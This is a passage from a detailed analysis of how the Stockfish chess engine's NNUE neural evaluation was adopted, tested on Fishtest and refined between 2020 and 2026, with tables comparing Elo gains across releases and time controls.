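| Gain in Elo, with 95% error | 92.8 ± 2.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

When the Stockfish team announced the merge, they put the gain at more than 80 Elo, with the exact figure depending on the hardware. Both matches had a fixed length, so the results have no upward bias. The gain was only slightly smaller in the second match, where eight threads and twice the time gave the engines far more computing power.

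With the game durations assumed for Hirsch's tests, the two matches took about 5,800 core-hours, only slightly more than Hirsch's null-move patch needed to show a gain of about 1.5 Elo. Most of that computing time went into measuring the network's gain precisely. A 100-game match would nearly always have shown that the network was stronger.

The maintainers kept the classical evaluation as an option and tested whether the added code weakened it. They used an SPRT with bounds of −6 and −4 Elo, so even a version that lost 3 or 4 Elo had a good chance of passing. At STC the classical version won 6,502 games and lost 6,825, a loss of 3.2 Elo. At LTC it lost 1.1 Elo over 10,088 games. According to the commit message, there was no significant regression. But the error calculated from game pairs in the STC test is about 2.2 Elo, so the STC loss was probably real, though small compared with the 90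 Elo gained from neural evaluation.

The network achieved this gain even though it made the engine much slower. Both cp4space and Copeland put the speed with NNUE at about 50 million positions a second, half that of the classical version. The engine probably slowed because Nasu had designed his layers to match the speed of shogi evaluations, while Stockfish's classical evaluation was faster to compute. The size of the slowdown varied with the processor. A week after the merge, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020) reported that NNUE ran at 78% of the classical speed on a new Intel processor with instructions designed for neural networks.

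The curve that fits the project's measurements from early 2020 implies that halving the speed loses 210 × ln 2, or about 146 Elo, at STC, though those measurements covered speed differences of at most 16%. The rate that Thompson and colleagues found across six decades of chess programs gives a loss of about 73 Elo. At equal speed, the network would therefore have been worth roughly 165 to 240 Elo more than the classical evaluation. Ronald de Man, who rewrote the network's code for a variant of Stockfish, concluded in the forum that "NNs are much better than humans at writing evaluation functions", even after allowing for the time they take.

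When the maintainers merged the patch, users still had to download the network and turn it on themselves. The maintainers made it the default later in August. The release note for Stockfish 12, published on 2 September, attributes the jump in strength to the network and to the tuning of the rest of the engine around it. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a report on a tournament that began on the day of the merge, calls the prospect of NNUE in Stockfish a radical change to the architecture of the tournament's most successful champion.

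### Why small patches had not led to the network

By then, Fishtest had been running for more than seven years. Contributors had submitted thousands of changes to the evaluation, but no series of passing patches had replaced its hand-written terms with a trained network.

The networks of early summer are the strongest evidence that such a series was hard to find. A network that halves the engine's speed has to make up perhaps 100 Elo through better evaluation before it gains anything. Drost's network of 27 June had 10.5 million useful weights and still played 60 to 100 Elo below Stockfish. Under Fishtest's 2020 STC bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 Elo, it would have failed after about a thousand games. The idea would have looked bad, although the network needed little more than repairs to the program around it.

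But Fishtest doesn't require contributors to submit every intermediate stage. An author can work on a separate branch for a year and request a test only when the new version is stronger, which is roughly how NNUE arrived. So the acceptance rule explains why contributors didn't reach the network by accumulating patches, but not why nobody developed one separately and submitted it sooner. A more gradual route may also have existed. Shogi programmers had moved from hand-written terms to learned sums and then to a network, with competitive programs at each stage. Nobody knows whether learned sums would have passed Fishtest's tests in chess, where the classical evaluation was already very good.

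Fishtest also had no suitable way to find the weights. SPSA uses only the results of game pairs, which is enough to tune some dozens of values but not 10.5 million. Training on scored positions gives much more information, because the error on a single position shows which way to shift every weight that contributed to it. Contributors could have written a program to do this training, but it would have been a separate project that produced no patches to test until it was finished. Even after the merge, the training code stayed in Noda's repository, and Stockfish took only the code that uses the finished network.

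The data were less of an obstacle than the tools. Fishtest had been storing games for years, with positions, scores and results, and at least one volunteer trained a network on them in June. The games were not ideal for training because Fishtest ends them early once the result is clear, so the records contained no checkmates and few late endgames. Training also didn't require an organisation with large resources, since one person or a few people could produce a strong network within days, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

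Older hardware may explain why nobody did this much earlier. Nasu's design relies on AVX2, which Intel introduced in 2013, and Drost warned that Noda's programs would not run on his own older processor. But suitable processors were common by 2018, so hardware can't explain the last two years of the delay.

The remaining explanation is the distance between the shogi and chess programming communities. Nasu's paper was in Japanese, apart from a short abstract, and it described the network as a technique for shogi. Chess programmers knew about neural evaluation in general from AlphaZero, Leela and Giraffe, an earlier chess engine whose network ran on an ordinary processor but whose search was slower than one with NNUE. They lacked the combination of a large first layer, small later layers and incremental updates that made a network fast enough for alpha-beta search.

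The dates support this explanation. More than two years passed between Nasu's paper and Drost's announcement, and only 67 days between the announcement and the merge. If the main difficulty had been technical, the work would probably have taken much longer once people knew about it. But the merge also came quickly because shogi programmers had already spent more than a decade developing learned evaluations, and Noda had worked on the port before most chess programmers heard of it.

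### What Fishtest contributed

Fishtest gave the developers a result they could rely on. During June and July, the evidence came from forum posts, private matches on different machines and tournaments whose results sometimes conflicted. When ChickenLogic saw one of his first networks easily beat the one supplied with the program, he asked the others to run a tournament and tell him he wasn't crazy. Two days of testing on Fishtest produced 100,000 games against the current Stockfish under controlled conditions, with an error of about 2 Elo. The maintainers merged the patch 56 hours after the first of the two tests began.

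The network also depended on seven years of earlier patches, which had refined the search around it. The first networks were trained on scores that Stockfish produced by searching positions to a depth of eight plies with its classical evaluation, so the scores reflected the hand-written terms and tuned weights that the network would later replace. A weaker engine would have produced poorer training scores.

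Small patches became useful again almost immediately. On the day of the merge, the maintainers accepted a change that used the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster classical evaluation otherwise (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). The change gained about 20 Elo, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Contributors then adapted the search to the network. By February 2021, the new search rules had made the engine weaker when it used the classical evaluation, so the chess site Lichess went back to an older Stockfish for users whose browsers could not run the network.

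## How the networks have been improved since 2020

Stockfish had a new default network four days after the merge, and contributors have kept replacing it since. They train networks on their own computers, not on Fishtest. The training program works in rounds called epochs and saves the network along the way, so one run can produce hundreds of candidates. Contributors often compare the promising ones at home in matches that limit both sides to 25,000 positions per move, so that a slower network has no disadvantage. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they upload the best one to Fishtest, and the workers download it along with the code. Even if the patch changes only the name of the network file, it has to pass at STC and LTC like any other patch.

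A small change in training can be enough to improve a network. VandeVondele (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211213-0617*, used the same positions as before but slightly lowered the initial learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The new network won 13,492 games and lost 13,191 at short time control (STC), an apparent gain of 2 Elo.

### Early adjustments around the network

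On the day of the merge, the maintainers had already restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material. They left lopsided positions to the classical evaluation, which was especially fast there because it could stop early once one side was clearly ahead. In tests of this rule, NCM lists 560 wins and 400 losses in 3,168 games at short time control, and 287 wins and 183 losses in 3,200 games at long time control. The apparent gains are 18 and 11 Elo, but an SPRT that stops this early tends to overestimate gains. The Chessprogramming wiki's figure of 20 Elo is therefore probably too high, at least for slow games.

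The search also needed adjusting. Two days after the merge, Vizvezdenec (2020) argued in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* that the new evaluation had left the search far from its best settings, especially where it used the evaluation to decide what to prune. A patch that simply pruned more often appeared to gain 6 Elo at STC and 3 at LTC.

Contributors then used SPSA on the network's own numbers, although they could tune only a tiny share of the 10.5 million weights. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20201014-1128*, wanted to tune a layer with 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights. Any table of this size can be written as

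W = σ₁T₁ + σ₂T₂ + … + σ₃₂T₃₂

where each T is a simpler table and each σ, called a singular value, is a single number. He kept the tables fixed and tuned the singular values, which reduced 1,024 parameters to 32.

SFisGOD (2020) tuned biases, the constants that a layer adds to its totals, using 200,000 very fast games (*Dev Builds » 20201108-0736*). SFisGOD (2021) tuned several hundred weights and biases in two runs (*Dev Builds » 20210805-0652*).

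| Date | Values tuned | Apparent gain at STC | Apparent gain at LTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 32 singular values | 6.1 Elo | 0.9 Elo |
| November 2020 | 33 biases | 1.7 Elo | 1.1 Elo |
| August 2021 | 256 weights and 264 biases | 1.3 Elo | 1.0 Elo |
| August 2024 | 208 weights and 437 biases | 1.2 Elo | 1.3 Elo |

The last of these gains was partly accidental. Linmiao Xu had tuned two groups of values separately, but a faulty script applied the results to an older network than the one he had tuned (*Dev Builds » 20240820-1859*, 2024). Both versions passed STC anyway. He combined them to see whether the gains would add up, and the combination passed both stages. The tuning took 166,000 games at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move. At nine minutes per game, that is about 25,000 core-hours, nearly three times as many as the two tests that confirmed the result.

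### A new architecture and new training data

The maintainers merged the first major redesign of the network, by Tomasz Sobczyk, on 18 May 2021. The commit message, reproduced by Chess Engines Diary (2021), describes a first layer with 512 totals for each king instead of 256. The new network also flips the board for Black instead of rotating it, which removes one of the oddities inherited from shogi.

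The later layers now came in eight versions, and Stockfish chose one by the number of pieces on the board. One version handled positions with 29 to 32 pieces, another those with 25 to 28, and so on down to the endgame. Only one version ran in each position, so this took almost no extra time. Sobczyk also added a direct path from the inputs to the final score, which let the network learn the basic value of each piece more easily. The old network's scores had been too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material. This may be another reason why using the classical evaluation in such positions had helped.

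The new network made Stockfish 15 to 20% slower, and its advantage shrank as the engines searched more.

| Time control | Games | Draws | Gain in Elo | Gain in normalized Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STC, 1 thread | 10,000 | 75% | 21.7 | 44 |
| LTC, 1 thread | 20,000 | 88% | 5.9 | 17 |
| 20 seconds + 0.2, 8 threads | 34,272 | 91% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6, 8 threads | 45,544 | 95% | 0.4 | 2 |

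The normalized figures, calculated from the game pairs, fall almost as steeply as the ordinary ones, so the rising share of draws does not explain the decline. The last match used the looser bounds meant for patches that don't have to gain strength. A refined version of the inputs followed in August. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) shows apparent gains of 2.8 Elo at STC and 3.9 at LTC.

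The redesign came with a new training program, started by Gary Linscott. It used PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and ran on graphics cards. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 14, the program could produce a high-quality network in a couple of hours. Contributors could therefore try many more designs and sets of training positions.

For the May network, VandeVondele used 64 billion positions, which the previous network had scored using a search. In June contributors turned to games that Leela had played against itself, and JWmer (2021) submitted a network trained on them (*Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*). The data came in many small files, which the contributors shuffled by giving them random names and joining them (Next Chess Move, *Update default net to nn-8e47cf062333.nnue*).

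Leela's network is slow, but this matters much less for producing training data, because each position needs to be scored only once. Stockfish's small network can learn from these scores and then run at its usual speed. According to the announcement of version 14, the free exchange of data was essential to the progress made. The tests do not isolate the effect of the shared data, because contributors usually changed the training settings or the starting network at the same time. For example, VandeVondele (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211129-1156*, continued training an existing network on a mixture of Leela and Stockfish data. The apparent gains were 2.1 Elo at STC and 3.4 at LTC.

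### Larger networks that needed slower games

Better data also made larger networks worth trying. At Vizvezdenec's suggestion, Linmiao Xu increased the first layer from 1,024 totals per king to 1,536 (*Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*, 2023). Next Chess Move's *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* and *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023) document the next two enlargements. SFNN is the project's name for its successive network designs.

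| | SFNNv6 | SFNNv7 | SFNNv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals per king | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Gain at 25,000 positions per move | 26.9 Elo | 21.1 Elo | 16.2 Elo |
| Result at STC | −6.1 Elo | −7.2 Elo | −6.6 Elo |
| 180 seconds + 1.8, 1 thread | +2.3 Elo | +2.5 Elo | −0.8 Elo |
| 60 seconds + 0.6, 8 threads | +4.2 Elo | +2.4 Elo | +1.2 Elo |
| Epochs of training | 2,800 | 3,600 | 4,760 |

All three networks failed their tests at short time control, but the maintainers merged them because they passed in slower games or on eight threads. SFNNv8 failed even at 180 seconds per game on one thread and passed only on eight threads.

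When the engine searched the same number of positions with each network, the gain per enlargement fell from 27 to 16 Elo, but the enlargements were also getting proportionally smaller. Per doubling of the layer, the gains were 46, 51 and 50 Elo. Increasing the layer's size was therefore still improving the network's evaluations at about the same rate, although changes in the training data may account for part of this. The limit was speed, as SFNNv7 was 7% slower than its predecessor and SFNNv8 was another 12.5% slower.

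### Removing the classical evaluation

In July 2023 the maintainers removed the classical evaluation, which made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. According to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept it in case it led to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had led to neither. By then, Stockfish used it only in nearly decided positions, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes.

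In three matches of 100,000 games each, removing the code lowered Stockfish's measured strength by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo, with an error of about 1 Elo in each. The loss was almost certainly real, and the maintainers accepted it so that they would no longer have to maintain the code.

Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the classical evaluation, as Stockfish's announcement of that version confirms. The Chess Programming Wiki credits the removal to Stockfish 16, but that version came out on 30 June 2023, and the removal commit in Chess Engines Diary's *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) is timestamped 11 July. Lichess' *SF wiki exploration* quotes project documentation that dates the removal to August 2023, which also rules out version 16. The same documentation estimates that the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network.

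### The second network

The commit message for the removal of the classical evaluation had suggested that the change might lead to a faster, less accurate neural evaluation for certain positions. Linmiao Xu and a contributor called mstembera added one in January 2024. *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* (Bandihole, 2024) reproduces their commit message. The second network had only 128 totals per king and learned only from positions in which one side was far ahead in material. As a general evaluation, it was 318 Elo weaker than a network of the same size that had learned from ordinary positions. But Stockfish used it only for lopsided positions, and it passed with apparent gains of 2.0 Elo at both STC and LTC, about as much as the engine had lost by removing the classical evaluation.

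Stockfish used the second network for a little over two years. In May 2026, anematode removed it (*Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*), even though the removal had failed two tests with the looser bounds. At a short time control, the version without it won 8,492 of 33,696 games and lost 8,795, making it 3.1 Elo weaker. At a very slow time control, it was 0.5 Elo weaker after 386,998 games.

Keeping the second network meant training and maintaining a separate design that had not benefited from improvements to the main one. Removing it slowed the engine by 2.5% on anematode's machine. Anematode argued that this slowdown should have lost more Elo than the tests showed, so the small network's inaccurate evaluations must have been weakening play. The argument is convincing for slow games, but in fast games (STC) the loss is close to what the slowdown alone would predict, at roughly 1 Elo per 1% of speed.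 In one of the slow games, Stockfish misjudged a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, apparently because the material difference made it use the small network to evaluate every position.

### Threat inputs

The largest change to the network's inputs since 2021 came on 12 November 2025. Until then, each input combined a piece's square with a king's square. No input recorded whether a bishop on b5 was attacking a knight on c6, so the network had to compute such relationships from the separate inputs for the two pieces.

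sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, added inputs for pairs of pieces. An input is 1 when the second piece stands on a square that the first one attacks. For example, the input for "white bishop on b5, black knight on c6" switches on when both pieces are there. If the second piece belongs to the same side, the input records a defence instead of a threat. The older inputs remained alongside the new ones.

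These inputs take more work to update than the older ones. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the engine has to update the inputs for everything the knight attacked from g1 or now attacks from f3, and for every piece that attacks either square. The move may also open or block a line for a rook, bishop or queen. Pohl (2025), in *Stockfish TI is coming*, put the loss of speed at 20 to 25% compared with a network of the same size without threat inputs. The project measured about 1.1 Elo per 1% of speed in 2023, and at that rate the slowdown lowers strength by 25 to 32 Elo, which the new inputs have to make up through more accurate evaluation.

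| Time control | Games | Wins | Losses | Apparent gain, with 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STC | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 2.0 ± 1.4 Elo |
| LTC | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 3.8 ± 2.0 Elo |
| Very slow | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 7.0 ± 2.7 Elo |

The gain appears to grow with thinking time, whereas the gain from the 2021 redesign shrank. All three figures come from SPRTs and are probably too high, and the testers accidentally gave both engines half the usual memory in the slowest games. Still, the slower tests needed fewer games to pass, which also suggests a larger gain. A forum participant, syzygy, explained in Pohl's thread that the engine needs enough time to make up for its lower speed, and that more accurate scores may make the search more efficient.

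The gain also depended on the processor. On ARM processors, which most phones use, it was 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo in a match of 73,728 games at LTC. A developer quoted in Pohl's thread had earlier put the gain on ARM at about 15 Elo, when the same inputs gave no gain on Intel and AMD processors.

The commit message lists ten co-authors besides sscg13. Their work took more than half a year and over 11,000 messages of discussion. They built on work in three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, which had already adopted threat inputs. There is no published count of the failed attempts, but Pohl mentions that earlier versions had lost strength at STC because of the slowdown.

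The basic idea was also older. A comment on cp4space's article, written when Stockfish had both its original trainer and the new PyTorch one, describes a much larger network that received information about attacks on each square. It was slower but seemed stronger than the network of the time, but the design Stockfish adopted in May 2021 had no such inputs. In the 2026 thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (Bao, syzygy and Anstey), Chris Bao, who posts as sscg13, stressed that threat inputs need careful optimisation and work better with large networks, which take longer to train. However, he estimated that a 300 MB network with threat inputs would be around 100 Elo weaker than one of 100 MB.

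### Refining the threat network

Contributors started improving threat inputs as soon as they were merged, before Stockfish 18 brought them to ordinary users in January 2026. The first speedup of the new code came the day after the merge. VandeVondele retrained the network within a week (*Dev Builds » 20251117-1300*, 2025) and again before the end of November (*Dev Builds » 20251130-2058*, 2025).

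Contributors then removed some of the new inputs. sscg13 deleted those for attacks on kings, which made the network 13 MB smaller and removed some of the updating needed after each move (*Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). The next version dropped all threat inputs that included a king. Esparza and Herchen used this change to simplify the updating code, and their speedups passed two tests at short time control (*Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*, 2026).

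In April, anematode (2026) added inputs for pawns that stand directly in front of other pawns and block them (*Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*). The existing code needed little change, because it could treat the blocked square as one that the pawn attacks. The developers of two other engines, Stormphrax and Reckless, had already had similar ideas. A month later, Wang (2026) submitted a network from a new version of the training program (*Dev Builds » 20260504-0642*).

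| Change | Apparent gain at STC | Apparent gain at LTC |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, 17 November 2025 | 1.6 Elo | 1.4 Elo |
| Retrained network, 30 November 2025 | 1.2 Elo | 2.4 Elo |
| No threats against kings, February 2026 | 2.4 Elo | 1.5 Elo |
| Blocked pawns, April 2026 | 2.5 Elo | 1.4 Elo |
| New training program, May 2026 | 3.5 Elo | 1.3 Elo |

The gains at LTC add up to 8 Elo, about twice the 3.8 Elo that threat inputs brought when they were merged. This sum overstates the total improvement because it includes only tests that passed, and some of the training improvements might also have helped the old network. But the gains suggest that the first version of a new architecture captures only part of its value.

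Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses the sixteenth version of the architecture. According to Stockfish's announcement, this version drops redundant threat inputs and adds new ones for pairs of pawns. Contributors also began to use quantization-aware training. Training programs normally work with fractions, but Stockfish uses small whole numbers. Rounding the finished weights makes the network slightly less accurate. Quantization-aware training simulates this rounding during training, so the network learns weights that still work well after rounding. The announcement gives no separate Elo figure for either change.

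### Training that Fishtest does not count

Much of the work on these networks happens before a test begins. SFNNv8 went through six stages of training, and after each stage Linmiao Xu chose a strong candidate as the starting point for the next. Fishtest's statistics include the finished network's games, but not the training runs or the candidates he discarded at home.

Training has also become more systematic. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 18, contributors now use standard recipes that link the training stages automatically and let others reproduce the training. By then they could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

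Training now takes so much computing power that contributors look for ways to save it. In August 2026 tony (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, submitted a network trained with a simpler optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights. Training was about 5% faster and needed less memory, but the network was slower to evaluate because fewer of its intermediate values were zero. The network failed at STC after 376,800 games, with a loss of 0.6 Elo, even under the looser bounds. It passed easily when the testers limited the engines by positions searched instead of by time. It also passed two tests in slow games, with apparent gains of 1.0 and 1.7 Elo, and the maintainers merged it. The contributors did not know why the new optimizer produced fewer zeros or why the network did better in slow games.

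Fishtest's records describe the research behind Stockfish less completely than they did before 2020. A failed patch to the classical evaluation usually left a failed test on Fishtest, but a failed network may leave no public record. If researchers measure effort by the number of tests, they leave out the graphics cards, the Leela games that supplied the data and the experiments in other engines, and so overestimate how much progress each test since 2020 has produced.

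## How much strength came from small changes and how much from the neural network

A match between two releases measures the combined effect of all the work done between them, on Fishtest and elsewhere. Comparing releases from before, during and after the switch to NNUE gives a rough idea of how much strength came from that merge and how much from the many smaller changes around it.

### Strength by release

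No single series of matches covers all the years since 2013. The best record of the early years is a tournament between monthly versions of Stockfish. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Hair played 57 versions against each other, with 100 games per pairing and a time limit of one minute per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. He later added four more versions, so the record runs from December 2012 to April 2017. His ratings have an error of about 9 Elo.

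The Stockfish project ran a similar tournament for versions 7 to 15, at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. Both tournaments include version 7, so the table joins them by setting that version's rating to zero. The results agree well where they overlap, with version 8 rated 90 Elo above version 7 in Hair's games and 96 in the project's.

The table also shows the gain the project reported for each release over the previous one. The gains for versions 8 to 10 come from the 40,000-game matches at LTC, and the others come from Stockfish's release announcements. The last two columns are from the Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list. Its fast games use 8 seconds plus 0.08 seconds per move, and its slow games use 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

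| Version | Released | Gain reported by the project | Self-play rating, version 7 = 0 | Independent list, fast | Independent list, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Apr 2013 | – | −356 | – | – |
| 4 | Aug 2013 | – | −270 | – | – |
| DD | Nov 2013 | – | −206 | – | – |
| 5 | May 2014 | – | −149 | – | – |
| 6 | Jan 2015 | 50 | −82 | – | – |
| 7 | Jan 2016 | 60 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | Nov 2016 | 100 | 96 | 3032 | 3279 |
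| 9 | Feb 2018 | 69 | 142 | 3083 | 3289 |
| 10 | Nov 2018 | 66 | 200 | 3129 | 3322 |
| 11 | Jan 2020 | 50 | 231 | 3158 | 3383 |
| 12 | Sep 2020 | – | 406 | 3326 | 3488 |
| 13 | Feb 2021 | – | 477 | 3363 | 3534 |
| 14 | Jul 2021 | – | 553 | 3409 | 3556 |
| 15 | Apr 2022 | 36 | 628 | 3461 | 3605 |
| 16 | Jun 2023 | up to 50 | – | 3515 | 3607 |
| 17 | Sep 2024 | up to 46 | – | 3522 | 3617 |
| 18 | Jan 2026 | up to 46 | – | 3553 | 3627 |
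| 19 | Sep 2026 | up to 44 | – | – | – |

The table leaves out the smaller releases. One of them, version 17.1, gained up to 20 Elo over version 17 according to the Stockfish project, and the 46 Elo between versions 17 and 18 includes that gain. The independent list is noisy. In slow games it rates version 15.1 nine points below version 15, although the later version is almost certainly stronger, so differences of about ten points mean little.

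Stockfish improved fastest right after Fishtest began. Between 21 February 2013 and 22 February 2014, it gained 213 Elo in Hair's games. The usual figure for Fishtest's first year is 120 Elo, but that comes from the rating lists of CCRL, a group that tests engines against many different opponents. Even a gain of 120 Elo, all of it from small patches, is more than Stockfish gained from the neural network in August 2020.

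### Before the network, the jump and afterwards

Stockfish 11 was the last release without a neural network, and Stockfish 12 was the first with one. Adding up the gains before, during and after that switch gives three totals for each way of measuring.

| Measure | Up to version 11 | From 11 to 12 | After version 12 | Share of the middle column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, versions 3 to 19 | 587 | 174 | about 408 | 15% |
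| Independent list, fast, versions 8 to 18 | 126 | 168 | 227 | 32% |
| Independent list, slow, versions 8 to 18 | 104 | 105 | 139 | 30% |
| Independent list, slowest, versions 8 to 18 | 131 | 90 | 135 | 25% |

The slowest games on the list allow 144 seconds plus 1.12 seconds per move. In the first row, the total after version 12 is the sum of 222 Elo from the project's tournament and up to 186 Elo from the last four announcements. The shares are higher on the independent list mainly because it starts at version 8 and so misses the rapid early gains.

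The network accounts for only part of the 174 Elo that version 12 gained over version 11. In Pohl's tests, a development version from July 2020 that still used the classical evaluation was 33 Elo stronger than version 11. The network added 93 Elo in the first of the two matches before the merge. That leaves roughly 50 Elo for the patches of the following four weeks, such as the rule for lopsided positions. This division is approximate because the test conditions differed, but it suggests that the merge contributed a little over half of the gain. The merge accounts for about 8% of the total self-play gain from version 3 to version 19.

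The network's share depends heavily on what counts as its contribution. Many of the small changes since 2020 were changes to the network, so contributors could not have made them without it. When the maintainers removed the classical evaluation in 2023, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation. If the first network was worth 93 Elo, later networks had added nearly 160. By then Stockfish had gained about 1,030 Elo in self-play since version 3, so neural evaluation as a whole would account for about a quarter of the gain. Even that may be too high, because contributors had spent three years adapting the search to the network, and the search no longer suited the classical evaluation.

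Other data from the project help separate the effect of evaluation from that of search. Version 9 examined 208 million positions to search the starting position to a depth of 30 plies. The last version before the network needed 41 million, as did version 12 with the network, and version 17 needed only 6 million. Small patches to the search therefore cut the work by a factor of five before the switch to the network and by more than six afterwards, while the switch itself hardly changed it. These are single searches from one position, and a program can reach a greater depth by skipping moves it should have examined. Still, they suggest that the jump in strength came from better judgement of positions rather than deeper search.

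The effect of better judgement shows more directly in how much Stockfish gains from endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. According to the Stockfish project, tablebases for up to six pieces added about 16 Elo to each of versions 9, 10 and 11, but only 7 to version 12 and less than 3 to version 15. The gain probably shrank because the newer versions already played those endgames nearly correctly.

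The network also made further progress easier for a while. In the project's tournament, Stockfish gained 57 Elo a year from version 7 to version 11 and 137 a year from version 12 to version 15. The independent list also shows faster gains, rising from 39 to 83 Elo a year in fast games and from 32 to 72 in slow ones. Progress slowed after version 15. The announced gains since then come to at most 42 Elo a year, and the independent list shows gains of 24 Elo a year in fast games and 6 in slow ones up to version 18. Some of that slowdown is due to how Elo works when most games are drawn.

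### The jump in years of ordinary progress

How long small patches would have taken to match the neural network's gain depends on which period's rate of progress one treats as normal.

| Period | Elo per year | Years needed for 100 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Fishtest's first year, in Hair's games | 213 | 0.5 |
| Versions 7 to 11, in the project's tournament | 57 | 1.7 |
| Versions 10 to 11, as announced | 44 | 2.3 |
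| 2016 to 2021, as announced | 80 | 1.25 |
| 2016 to 2021, without the jump | 62 | 1.6 |

The third row uses the 50 Elo that the project announced for version 11, which came out less than 14 months after version 10. The 80 Elo a year in the fourth row is from the announcement of version 14, which was at least 400 Elo stronger than version 7. The network arrived between those two versions, so using this rate as the normal pace makes the jump look smaller than it was. The last row subtracts 90 Elo for the network from the 400.

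The best estimate is therefore around two years, since the developers were working at the pace of versions 7 to 11 when the network arrived. The longer history of computer chess gives a similar figure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner, around 800 Elo, to superhuman level. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, so programs gained about 42 Elo a year, or 100 Elo every 2.4 years. That is close to the 44 Elo a year before the jump, although ratings against humans and ratings between engines are not quite on the same scale.

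Merging the network produced a much larger jump in strength than other patches did. Under the assumptions used earlier for the pass rates, a typical accepted patch is truly worth about 1.2 Elo, so the merge added as much as nearly 80 of them. The gain was also more than twice the 42 Elo that Stockfish gained from August to September 2013, the best month in Hair's record.

The gain from the neural network looks much less unusual against the history of the field. Two years of progress is small beside the five decades that programs needed to overtake people, and chess engines had made jumps of this size before. In the discussion of Hair's results, a participant called Ozymandias contrasted Stockfish's "cumulative evolution" with the revolutions of Rybka. On the CCRL list he quoted, Rybka 3 was 101 Elo stronger than the version before it. The change to Stockfish was also sudden only in the official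 version, which followed two months of gradual work by volunteers.

### How much the Elo figures can bear

These sums combine matches played under very different conditions, and the conditions can change a gain by a factor of two.

Stockfish's measured gains are largest in self-play. In Hair's games, it gained 213 Elo during Fishtest's first year, 1.8 times the usual figure of 120. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found a similar ratio over a longer period. From version 3 to version 13, Stockfish gained 631 Elo in the project's own tests and 379 on the CCRL list. The table above, which joins two tournaments, gives 832 Elo for the same ten releases, so even self-play totals can differ by 200 Elo. Self-play also exaggerates the network's gain. Pohl rated a network version 61 Elo above the July development version when both played other engines, compared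 with 93 Elo in the match on Fishtest. The total gain since 2013 is therefore much smaller when measured against other engines, but the network's share of it changes much less.

Draws reduce measured Elo gains more when the engines have more time. On the Computer Chess Index, version 12's gain over version 11 falls from 168 Elo in fast games to 105 in slow ones and 90 in the slowest. This decline does not necessarily mean that the network helps less when the search is deeper, because matches between versions 17 and 14 show that the Elo gap can shrink even as the difference in strength grows.

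| Version 17 against version 14, equal time | Elo, balanced openings | Elo, unbalanced openings | Game-pair rating, balanced | Game-pair rating, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short time control | 108 | 165 | 155 | 185 |
| Long time control | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |

With balanced openings, version 17's lead drops by a third when the games get longer. With openings that favour one side it stays the same. The last two columns use a measure that the project prefers for such comparisons, and which differs from the normalized Elo that Fishtest uses for its bounds:

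game-pair rating = 100 × log₁₀( (2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½) )

The game-pair measure ignores level pairs. In the long games with balanced openings, version 17 won 1,196 pairs by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1½–½. It lost 131 pairs by ½–1½ and none by 0–2. Counting each 2–0 win twice gives a ratio of 14,671 to 131, or 112, which corresponds to a rating of 205. Another 22,234 pairs ended level, which lowers the ordinary Elo figure to 72. On the game-pair measure, the newer version's lead clearly grows with more time, whichever openings the testers use. Stockfish's very slow progress on the independent list since version 15 is therefore partly a result of the list's balanced openings.

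Unbalanced openings do not widen every gap between versions, however. In the project's tournament, version 15 led version 14 by 74 Elo with unbalanced openings and by 50 and 42 with two balanced collections. Version 12 led version 11 by 174 Elo with unbalanced openings and by 217 and 174 with the balanced collections. The older versions still made enough mistakes in such fast games to produce decisive results from balanced positions, so the widening effect became important only as the engines got stronger.

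Recent releases are hard to compare with older ones because the test openings seem to have changed. According to a participant in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the project stopped using balanced openings in its regression tests with the release of version 16 in June 2023, because so few games were decisive that the tests wasted resources. The gains of "up to" 44 to 50 Elo announced since then were probably measured with unbalanced openings, while the 50 Elo gain between versions 10 and 11 dates from when the project used balanced ones. In a thread that Pohl started, Dietrich Kappe estimated that version 15.1's gain of 26 Elo with unbalanced openings would be about 13 with normal ones. If the same factor applies to versions 16 to 19, their combined gain falls from 186 Elo to about 93, which would mean that gains in ordinary Elo have shrunk even though the announced gains have stayed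 steady.

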